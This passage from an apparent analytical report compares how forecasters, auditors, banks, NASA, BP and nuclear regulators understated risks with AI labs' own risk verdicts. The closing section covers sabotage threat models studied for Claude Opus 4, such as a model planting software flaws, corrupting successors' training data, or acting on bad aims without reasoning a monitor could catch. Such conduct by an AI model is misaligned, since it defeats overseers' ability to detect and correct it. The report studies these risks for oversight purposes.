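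Owning a firm has a more consistent effect. In Lamont's data, forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, while the 11 who founded firms bearing their own names began to make forecasts much further from the consensus. Mitchell and Pearce found that economists whose firms bore their names forecast interest rates 0.13 to 0.22 points further from the average than other economists did, and the dollar's exchange rate 1.7 yen further. Different incentives are a natural explanation, since all these economists could see the same public data, but bold people may also be more likely to start firms. When Mitchell and Pearce allowed for lasting differences between individuals, the differences between types of employer were no longer significant.

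Marinovic (2015), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, used the *Business Week* forecasts for 1972 to 2004 to estimate how much weight economists gave their own evidence. They gave it about 27%, whereas an honest forecaster would have given it about 13%. This is exaggeration, the opposite of herding. However, the estimate will be too high if the economists started with different views of the economy.

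Even if forecasters exaggerated on this scale, they would hardly ever predict a recession. If everyone starts by expecting 2.5% growth, a forecaster who gives their own evidence a weight of 27% will predict a fall in output only if that evidence points to growth below about −6.8%. An honest forecaster would need evidence pointing to growth below −16%. Economists rarely have private evidence of falls that large.

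The economists were also too pessimistic on average. They forecast growth of 2.7%, but it was 3.2% according to the latest official figures. Part of that gap may be due to later revisions of the official figures rather than errors by the forecasters. But it is hard to see how clients who wanted good news could have made the forecasts too low.

An anonymous survey may not remove the incentive. Industry experts cited by Marinovic say forecasters often submit the same numbers they have already prepared for publication, because preparing a second set is a nuisance. Forecasts in the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey were even more spread out than those in a named survey. This could mean that anonymity reduces herding, as the career view predicts, but Marinovic thinks the anonymous forecasters may exaggerate more. Komaki and Yajima also found less herding in anonymous surveys, but they used a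 crude measure and no statistical test. The recession probabilities in the Philadelphia Fed's survey, which averaged 18% a year ahead, are therefore weaker evidence of what forecasters privately believed than one would expect from an anonymous survey.

Stock analysts provide a better test because some of them went from being named to being anonymous. In *Anonymous Forecasts*, Lin studied what happened when the data company Thomson Reuters switched to anonymous research. Compared with analysts who were still named, the anonymous ones became less optimistic and more accurate. The change was larger for analysts who were harder to identify by other means, as we'd expect if anonymity caused it.

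This fits the payer view better than the career view. Analysts who had been staying close to the consensus would have moved away from it in both directions, but these analysts became less optimistic. Lin attributes the change to brokerages putting less pressure on them to please clients. The change was larger at brokerages without an existing investment banking relationship with the company, which is harder to explain because they had less business to protect. Perhaps those brokerages were trying harder to win the company's business, or perhaps a company can guess which analyst works for its own bank.

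### New rules for analysts

In April 2003, ten of the largest Wall Street firms settled with US regulators over conflicts of interest in their research. The settlement and related rules were meant to separate stock analysts from their banks' deal-making. Analysts who sincerely believed their recommendations would have had no reason to change them under the new rules.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became less frequent and more informative after analysts' incentives changed. But many brokerages also replaced their five-grade rating scale with a three-grade one, which could have had a similar effect. Suppose a brokerage rates 30 shares "strong buy", 30 "buy" and 40 "hold" or worse. If it drops the top grade, relabels those shares "buy" and moves half of the old "buy" group down to "hold", its optimistic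 ratings fall from 60 to 45, although no analyst has changed their mind. The remaining "buy" ratings would be more informative because the weaker ones would be gone.

Agrawal and Chen found that conflicts of interest inflated recommendations most during the stock market bubble of the late 1990s. A comparison of the years before and after 2003 will therefore overstate the effect of the rules, because the end of the bubble would have brought some of the improvement anyway.

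The evidence as a whole still suggests that the rules helped. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the research and found that most studies associated the settlement and the new rules with better recommendations. Small investors may have gained less. A study of analysts' top picks twenty years later found improvements for institutional investors but different results for retail investors, according to Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (Wu, Wilson and Wu, 2017) notes that regulators had relaxed some of the settlement's terms by 2017. If pay and pressure caused the optimism, some of it should have returned.

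Analysts also behave differently when readers can check their work. Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng (2020), in *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*, studied a change that made some companies' official filings quicker and cheaper for investors to obtain. Analysts' forecasts for those companies became less optimistic, more accurate and less bold, and analysts disagreed less. The affected companies were effectively a random selection, so a bubble or a new rating scale can't explain the results.

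Better information for the analysts themselves could explain the gain in accuracy, but the changes were larger among analysts with stronger incentives to skew their forecasts. Chang and colleagues conclude that the skew was deliberate. The fall in boldness also counts against the career view. If analysts had been staying near the consensus for safety, better-informed readers should have made it safer to depart from it. Instead, these analysts seem to have been exaggerating, and they did so less when investors could easily catch them.

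### Fewer rivals and different payers

When two brokerages merge and both have an analyst covering the same company, the merged firm usually keeps only one, so the company loses an analyst for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) used such mergers to study competition and, as Marinovic notes, found that analysts were more biased when they had fewer competitors. An independent rival analyst makes it harder for a company to suppress bad news and easier for investors to notice when someone does.

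But a merger also changes which analysts remain. If the most pessimistic analyst leaves, the average forecast rises even if the others don't change their forecasts. Researchers therefore need either to follow the analysts who remain or to compare many mergers, across which optimists and pessimists should be about equally likely to leave.

In the early 1970s Moody's already charged the companies that issued bonds for its ratings, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The increase came in the bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, those that promised higher fees or were of lower quality.

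This is close to an ideal test, because both agencies were rating the same bonds and only Standard & Poor's changed who paid it. Missing information can't easily explain why its ratings rose when someone else started paying. The main weakness is that the change happened once, at one agency, and Standard & Poor's might have changed its methods or staff around the same time.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two later studies that support this view: Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found a wider gap in ratings when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them,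 and the difference between the two predicted later downgrades, so someone at the agency evidently had a better estimate than the one it sold.

Governments can also have an independent body make their forecasts. Frankel and Schreger found that eurozone governments' budget forecasts were too optimistic, especially when a government was already breaking the EU's deficit limit of 3% of GDP. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent fiscal body supplied the forecasts, but some of that difference could be because governments willing to create such a body were more honest to begin with.

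### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best test took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reports the readings. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

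Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. In the reformed group:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
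- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. These visits had no effect on the auditors' pay. The table compares the two groups at that point, across all pollutants. (The percentages are approximate, because they combine several of Duflo and colleagues' estimates.)

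| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors seem to have picked numbers that would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of their readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the repeat measurements did. Some auditors still picked such numbers after the reform, when 39% of auditors' readings fell in this range, against 14% of the repeat measurements.

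In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm's reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. Better auditors can't explain the result, because the same people, with the same training and equipment, reported differently depending on who had chosen and paid them.

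The reform changed what auditors knew as well as what they wanted to say, because the higher fee covered the cost of measuring. But the higher fee alone would probably have done little. Duflo and colleagues estimate that measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing readings, while the average payment rose by only 21,000. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit would have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings, unless something else made that risky.

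This complicates the distinction between ignorance and silence. An auditor who took no samples didn't know how much the plant was polluting, but that ignorance arose because the plant wanted a cheap, favourable report and could find someone to sell it one. When an organisation says it had no evidence of a problem, it matters whether anyone was paid to look.

We can't tell exactly which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. However, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary plants soon after the colleges had checked one of their other readings there, apparently because they realised that someone might check again.

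### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution barely changed.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The reduction in emissions came from the worst polluters, which still mostly exceeded the limit. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off power and water in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

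The average depends partly on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine, since these plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

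The trial lasted two years. Had it run longer, the colleges that repeated the measurements might have started colluding with the auditors. The reform made auditors more honest, but it didn't make plants more willing to submit an audit. About 30% of plants in each group submitted none in a typical year.

In every other audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hires its own auditor. AI labs, too, mostly choose which external evaluators to let in. The study's results may not apply where the regulator is weaker or the facts are harder to measure. But they show that the payer view can explain most of the missing bad news in at least one market, and that changing the incentives leads auditors to report much of it.

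### How much each view explains

Growth forecasts made a year ahead still miss mostly because recessions are hard to foresee. To predict a recession, forecasters would typically have had to cut their early forecasts by about three percentage points, but in the studies of named economists, incentives moved forecasts by a few tenths of a point. Anonymous forecasters didn't predict recessions a year ahead either, although they may not have been fully candid.

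These tests support the career-risk explanation least. Forecasters responded to publicity, but they used it to stand out at least as often as they stayed close to the consensus. Career risk could still explain some of the misses after a bad year had begun, but none of these studies tests that directly. A good test would compare what an economist told clients in, say, the spring of 2008 with what the same economist wrote privately at the time.

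The payer view does best where the person being judged chooses or pays the judge. The Gujarat trial and the bond ratings are strong evidence for it, and the anonymous analysts and the 2003 rules also support it. But the view explains little about growth forecasts, which no single client controls. The amount of bad news an institution leaves out therefore probably depends more on whether one interested party can replace its forecasters than on how cautious they are.

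Almost all of these tests concern common events whose outcomes are known quickly. A college could repeat a pollution reading ten days later, and a company announces its earnings every quarter. Suppose the auditors in Gujarat had instead estimated the annual chance of a fatal explosion at 0.1% per plant when it was really 1%. The 473 plants would have had about nine explosions in two years instead of the one they expected, and the regulator would have noticed. With a single plant, two years would almost certainly have passed without an explosion at either rate, so no accuracy bonus could have rewarded the auditor who gave the right estimate.

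Waiting for the event and then paying whoever forecast it best creates a different problem. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that it encourages dishonest forecasts from anyone who prefers money now to money later. Suppose a forecaster thinks the next recession has a 20% chance of coming in one year and an 80% chance of coming in ten. The reward is set by a proper scoring rule but paid only when the recession comes, and the forecaster values money 10% less for each year of delay. The forecaster then does best by reporting a 39% chance of the early recession, because the later reward is worth less to them.

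Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in data from forecasting tournaments that forecasters respond to this incentive. They conclude that existing forecasts of such events probably overstate the chance that the event will happen early. So a reward paid only when the disaster happens would lead forecasters to warn too often instead of too rarely, though a forecaster who expected to have changed jobs by then might ignore it.

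## How organisations have estimated the risk of their own accidents and losses

An AI lab that rates the danger of its own models is less like the IMF forecasting growth than like a bank estimating how many of its own borrowers will default, or a space agency estimating the chance of losing its own shuttle. In cases like these, we can ask whether someone inside the organisation had a worse estimate than the official one, and if so, what happened to it. (The same question arises when a lab's private and public reports differ.)

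### Banks' estimates of their loan losses

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers don't repay. Capital is expensive, so banks usually want to hold less of it. Under international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to work out how much they needed. The lower a bank's estimate of a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, the less capital it had to hold.

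Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that adopted these models, using data from 2008 to 2012. Supervisors had to approve each model first, so the banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank reported estimates both for loans whose capital requirements depended on those estimates and for loans whose requirements didn't.

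| | Capital depended on the estimate | Capital didn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Estimates that affected capital were too low in every year, while those that didn't were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

The two groups of loans went to different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same firm in the same year. These should be similar whatever the terms of the loan, because every bank is estimating the same thing. Yet the estimates were 22–29% lower when capital depended on them. Poor modelling doesn't explain this, since the models used to set capital were slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't.

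The errors were also largest where they saved the most capital. Under the rules, a small cut in an already low estimate greatly reduces the capital a bank must hold. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks put the average chance of default at 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. For every €100 of unsecured lending in that quarter, they held about €1.90 of capital instead of €6.10. Banks estimating honestly would show some of this pattern, because the loans with the lowest estimates will include many whose risk was underestimated by chance. But if chance were the whole explanation, the banks should have overestimated the risk of the quarter with the highest estimates, and they underestimated it by a factor of 1.2. Across all the loans whose capital depended on the models, Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks' capital was short by €34.7 billion, or 76% of what they held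 against the unsecured part.

The banks seem to have known that the loans they rated as safer were riskier than those ratings implied, because they charged higher interest on them, even when lending to the same firm in the same year. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on defaults, because Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from other records for a small part of the sample, and banks can charge more for reasons other than risk.

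Some of these low estimates may well have been honest, because each bank attracts the borrowers whose risk it underestimates. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of default, and three banks honestly estimate it at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%. The most optimistic bank needs the least capital, offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so 0.5% goes into the official records. But this should have led to lower interest rates on these loans, and the rates were higher.

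The banks therefore seem to have priced loans on a more pessimistic estimate than the one they gave supervisors, who didn't see interest rates. They don't seem to have revised old estimates, since those for existing loans barely moved when the new rules began to apply to them. The extra errors came from new loans. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to feed the models unfavourable information that depended on judgement, which could include doubts about a firm's managers.

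### Banks' estimates of their trading losses

Banks also estimate how much they could lose from trading. The usual measure is value-at-risk, which here means the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a well-calibrated bank should exceed its own figure about 0.63 times a quarter on average. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, counted how often 16 large banks in the US, Canada and Europe did so.

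| Period | Times exceeded per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

The banks overstated their risk in calm years and understated it during the financial crisis. These errors offset each other, so the banks look well calibrated over the whole period.

Because a crisis could push even an honest bank's losses above its estimate, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's equity (its shareholders' money as a share of its assets) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, its losses exceeded its own estimate 1.17 more times during that quarter, on average. Taking bigger risks wouldn't explain this, because a bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher estimate.

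They estimate that a bank in this position was understating its risk by roughly 20%. This is plausible because, if daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that understates its risk by 20% will have losses above its risk figure on about two days a quarter instead of 0.63. The relationship was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when regulators most needed accurate figures.

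A second test used the penalties for exceeding the figure too often. Regulators let a bank exceed its figure four times a year before they increase scrutiny and raise its capital requirement, so a bank that expects to cross that line anyway has less reason to be careful. Banks that had exceeded their figure four to eight times in the previous three quarters did so an average of 2.38 times in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 times for banks with three or fewer. Begley and colleagues argue that worse models are unlikely to explain the jump, because the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change suddenly at the line. But only 24 observations were above the line, excluding the banks that exceeded their figure most often, and banks that have already exceeded their figure several times probably do have worse models. This makes the test less convincing than the result on equity.

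None of this shows that anyone at these banks had calculated a higher figure. A bank can get a lower figure by choosing a different method, and Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with low equity chose less conservative methods. In such cases, the bank may never have calculated the higher figure, just as the pollution auditors in Gujarat who took no samples had no bad readings to hide.

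### The space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

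He also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Source of the estimate | Chance per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |

The Marshall engineers reported to managers whose estimate of the risk was more than 300 times lower, so the higher estimate existed but got lost between one level of the organisation and the next. The manufacturer's engineers were also far more optimistic than NASA's, so the disagreement wasn't simply between engineers and managers.

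The managers could also consult the failure record of earlier rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer responsible for protecting the public during launches, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that careful work might reduce the failure rate to below 1 in 100 for a single rocket, and each shuttle used two boosters of this type. NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

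The shuttle flew 135 missions, and the crew died on two of them. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more crews would have been about one in a million.

Feynman gave two possible reasons for the managers' estimate and didn't decide between them. They may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep funding NASA, or they may have sincerely believed the estimate because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The first reason would make the estimate a case of silence about a known risk, and the second a case of ignorance.

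NASA also explained away warnings without changing any stated probability. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, in one case through a third of the radius. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because a test had shown that a seal failed only when cut to its full radius, but the designers hadn't intended the seals to erode at all. NASA treated cracked turbine blades in the engines similarly. Aviation regulators count a crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete break, so by its definition no engine had ever failed.

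### The Macondo oil well

In April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig. The accident killed 11 people and spilled about 4.1 million barrels of oil, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill*.

Fourteen months before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP sent regulators a plan for the well, which they approved in about six weeks. CBS News reported that the plan repeatedly called an accidental spill "unlikely". Unredacted's *The Deepwater Horizon* (2010) reports that the plan also predicted "no significant adverse impacts" on beaches if one happened.

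BP's *Initial Exploration Plan* (2009) gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, which was well above the average rate of the actual leak. The well leaked for 87 days, according to the trade publication Hart Energy, which works out at about 47,000 barrels a day. The plan could also have been right to call a spill "unlikely", since unlikely things do happen. Its worst error was about BP's ability to respond. BP certified that it could respond "to the maximum extent practicable" to the worst case, on the grounds that its regional plan already covered a bigger spill. During the leak, its communications chief said "we are inventing new technologies on the go", as The New York Times (2010) reported. Even then, the words "maximum extent practicable" make it hard to say the certification was false.

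The plan noted that a blowout scenario was "not required". One paragraph gave the well's location as within ten miles of the coast, while the table below it gave the distance as 49 miles, which suggests that nobody checked the page carefully. It seems more likely that nobody had to make an estimate than that managers suppressed one.

Regulators later made their rules stricter, and BP's next exploration plan in the Gulf had to meet them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP wins OK for exploration plan in Gulf of Mexico* (2011). Another company planning a well in the Macondo block had to estimate a worst-case blowout, which it put at 2.23 million barrels over 109 days. In February 2026 BP revised its *Supplemental Development Operations Coordination Document* (2026), the plan for another project in the Gulf, to include a table of worst-case discharges. These figures show how bad a blowout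 could be, but not how likely it is.

### Nuclear reactors

In the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessments, analysts list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate the chance of each step and combine these into an overall probability. The estimate can be far too low if the list is incomplete. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. But if the analysts missed a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood disables both, the true figure is about 1 in 900.

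In 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out most of its backup power. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report by the US nuclear regulator, describes how critics then complained that calculated accident rates were much lower than the worldwide accident record implied, and that risk assessments hadn't predicted what happened at Fukushima. The commissioner who started the project thought that the first complaint oversimplified the statistics and the second misunderstood the models.

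Whether the record of nuclear accidents fits regulators' expectations depends on what one counts as an accident, and on whether old and new reactors belong in the same group. A common regulatory benchmark is one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 15,000 years, so we would expect 1.5 accidents. There were three famous ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Under the benchmark, the chance of three or more is 19%, so that count is consistent with it. But three reactors melted at Fukushima, which makes five damaged cores, and counts that include less famous accidents reach eight, which makes the benchmark look much too optimistic.

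Manufacturers estimate far lower risks for new designs. The French company Areva calculated one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for each of its EPR reactors, according to WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*. WISE, which campaigns against nuclear power, also quotes researchers who say that statistical studies have "almost universally" found that such calculations underestimate the risk. Accidents at older reactors can't refute Areva's figure because the EPR has extra safety systems, and the few EPRs would have to run for hundreds of thousands of years to support it.

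If analysts leave an accident sequence out of their study, there is no worse estimate for anyone to hide. In at least one case, though, officials did hide an unwelcome study. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, says the US Atomic Energy Commission kept a report on reactor accidents from the public until someone leaked it to the group in 1973, even though the report called major accidents "highly improbable".

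### Sound and overcautious self-assessments

Some organisations have judged their own risks well. Feynman admired the way NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. After the developers had tested their code, a separate group acted as a hostile customer and tried to find faults in it. NASA treated any error found at this stage as very serious, and had found only about six. Feynman saw none of the gradual lowering of standards that he had found with the boosters and engines.

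The software belonged to the same agency and programme, so NASA's culture can't fully explain the failures elsewhere. Some people's job was to find faults in the software, and its managers couldn't redefine a failed test as a success. But Feynman reported that managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because the shuttle had been flying successfully for so long.

The German banks were also accurate, or slightly too cautious, about loans where a low estimate saved them no capital. The banks with the most capital didn't underestimate defaults even where doing so would have saved them capital.

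It is harder to tell why some banks overstated their trading risk from 2002 to 2006. Begley and colleagues suggest that they wanted to avoid the extra scrutiny that comes when losses exceed the estimate too often. Some of the overstatement could also have been unintentional, because banks typically estimate risk using data from the past one to three years, and markets became calmer over much of this period.

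If fear of scrutiny was the cause, quick feedback can make an organisation too careful. But the same banks, under the same penalties, understated their risk when they were short of capital. A lower estimate helped them immediately, while the penalty would come later, if at all. So checking forecasts against outcomes may not keep forecasters honest if they urgently need a favourable estimate.

### Why accident inquiries can mislead

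We know about NASA's estimates and BP's plan because disasters prompted inquiries, which safe operations rarely do. Suppose the managers of 1,000 projects each call an accident "unlikely". Half are right, because the true chance is 1 in 1,000, and half are badly wrong, because it is 1 in 100. We would expect about five accidents in the second group and one or none in the first. Inquiries into these accidents would find a bad estimate about ten times out of eleven, even though half of all the estimates were sound.

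Inquiries also tend to find someone who gave a warning. Large projects usually have a few worried engineers, and we rarely hear about the ones whose fears came to nothing. *Challenger* shows how a pessimistic estimate can get lost between engineers and managers, but we can't infer from it how often this happens. Feynman partly avoided the problem by also looking at the engines and the software, neither of which had failed on that flight. He found the same decline in standards in the engines but not in the software, though two parts of one spacecraft are still a small sample.

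The bank studies have less of this problem because they include the loans that were repaid and the quarters when nothing went wrong, so they can show how common and how large the understatement was. However, Begley and colleagues started with 41 banks and could use only those that published enough detail, and the most secretive banks may have behaved differently. The German results cover one country over five years, although Behn and colleagues cite three other studies with similar findings elsewhere.

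The banks' understatement of 20–30% is probably a better guide to what organisations usually do than the shuttle managers' factor of 1,000. But banks' estimates are checked by supervisors and against the defaults that occur every year. An organisation estimating the chance of a disaster it has never had may face no such check, so its typical error could be a good deal larger.

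## What AI labs' risk statements have said, and what happened afterwards

No AI catastrophe has happened, so we can't count how often labs failed to predict one, as we did with forecasters and recessions. We can still check whether the evidence at the time supported a lab's risk assessment, and whether the lab changed that assessment before or after something went wrong.

The table lists selected verdicts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most are Anthropic's, because Anthropic rates the overall risk in words and has let outsiders review its reasoning.

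| Date | Lab and subject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent, biological and chemical weapons | Treated as "High" capability, as a precaution |
| October 2025 | Anthropic: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" risk |
| February 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex, cyberattacks | Treated as "High" capability, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: misalignment | "Very low" risk |
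| February 2026 | Anthropic: automated research | "Very low" risk |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: known types of chemical and biological weapon | "Very low" risk, changed to "low" in August |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: misalignment | "Very low" risk, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Anthropic: misalignment | "Low" risk |
| August 2026 | Anthropic: automated research | "Low" risk |
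| August 2026 | Anthropic: threshold for faster AI progress | Not met, but "less confident" |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 4, capability thresholds | "Not reached" |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic: same threshold, for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met, but "uncertain" |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic: same threshold, for the company's overall progress | Met, on expected progress |

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries describe what a model can do, while Anthropic's "low" and "very low" refer to the risk of harm after allowing for safeguards. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold while its developer still calls the risk low.

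OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the extra safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. It did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's "not reached" for Gemini 4 is less informative, because a model just below the threshold would get the same entry as one far below it.

### The pilot report of October 2025

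Bowman and colleagues gave three main reasons for their "very low" verdict on Claude Opus 4. They argued that the model was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or what it had done on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted across conversations. They also went through nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model planting flaws in software or corrupting its successors' training data.

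METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the verdict, after METR had read the unredacted report and interviewed key employees. Its main objection was to the claim about hidden reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory act on bad aims "instinctually", without writing down reasoning that a monitor could catch, but considered this unlikely in a model with such limited abilities. Anthropic fixed some of the problems METR raised. An early version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

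METR agreed in the summary of its review that the risk was "low", but later in the same review it agreed that the risk was "very low". The two ratings seem to have been nearly interchangeable in October 2025, but ten months later journalists reported a change from one to the other as news.

Nothing that happened in the following year contradicts the verdict on Opus 4. But two of the three reasons for it depended on the model's weaknesses, so they were bound to stop applying as models improved. By August 2026 one of those two, unreliability on complex tasks, was no longer among the main claims in Anthropic's argument. The company now relied on its models lacking strong "covert capabilities", on its tests for misalignment, and on its ability to limit the damage. Its rating rose by one step over the same period.

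These verdicts also came out weeks after the periods they covered. The pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) relied mainly on evidence from up to 20 August and came out on 28 October. The August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July and came out a month later.

### What the February verdict on automated research left out

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic also argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, in AI or any other important field, was very low. Its most capable model at the time was Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the evidence wasn't public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it included internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model.

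In May METR published its judgement that Anthropic's verdict of "very low" was right but the evidence for it was inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed with the verdict if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. It thought the survey showed little, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

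A small survey can't rule out a sizable minority who disagree. Suppose 20 employees, a hypothetical number, all say that a model couldn't replace a researcher. If they are a random sample, the share of all staff who disagree could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Dropping one of the 20 because they never answered raises that limit only to 15%. The miscounted answer therefore made little statistical difference, but it is more worrying as a sign that Anthropic may not have checked its evidence carefully.

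METR accepted Anthropic's verdict because of what it had learned since Opus 4.6's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research independently in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of them. In a simple count, Anthropic's verdict would be correct, like the forecasts of a recession in 2020, but a reader in February had no good reason to trust it.

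METR's other objection, which turned out to matter more, was that Anthropic had argued mainly about full automation and so had missed the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research before it could replace the researchers. This is the same kind of error as leaving a flood out of a reactor's risk assessment. By November Anthropic still didn't think its newest model was close to replacing its research staff, but had decided that the model met the company's threshold for faster progress.

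### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

That threshold is the doubling in the pace of AI progress that Anthropic might "observe or expect". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

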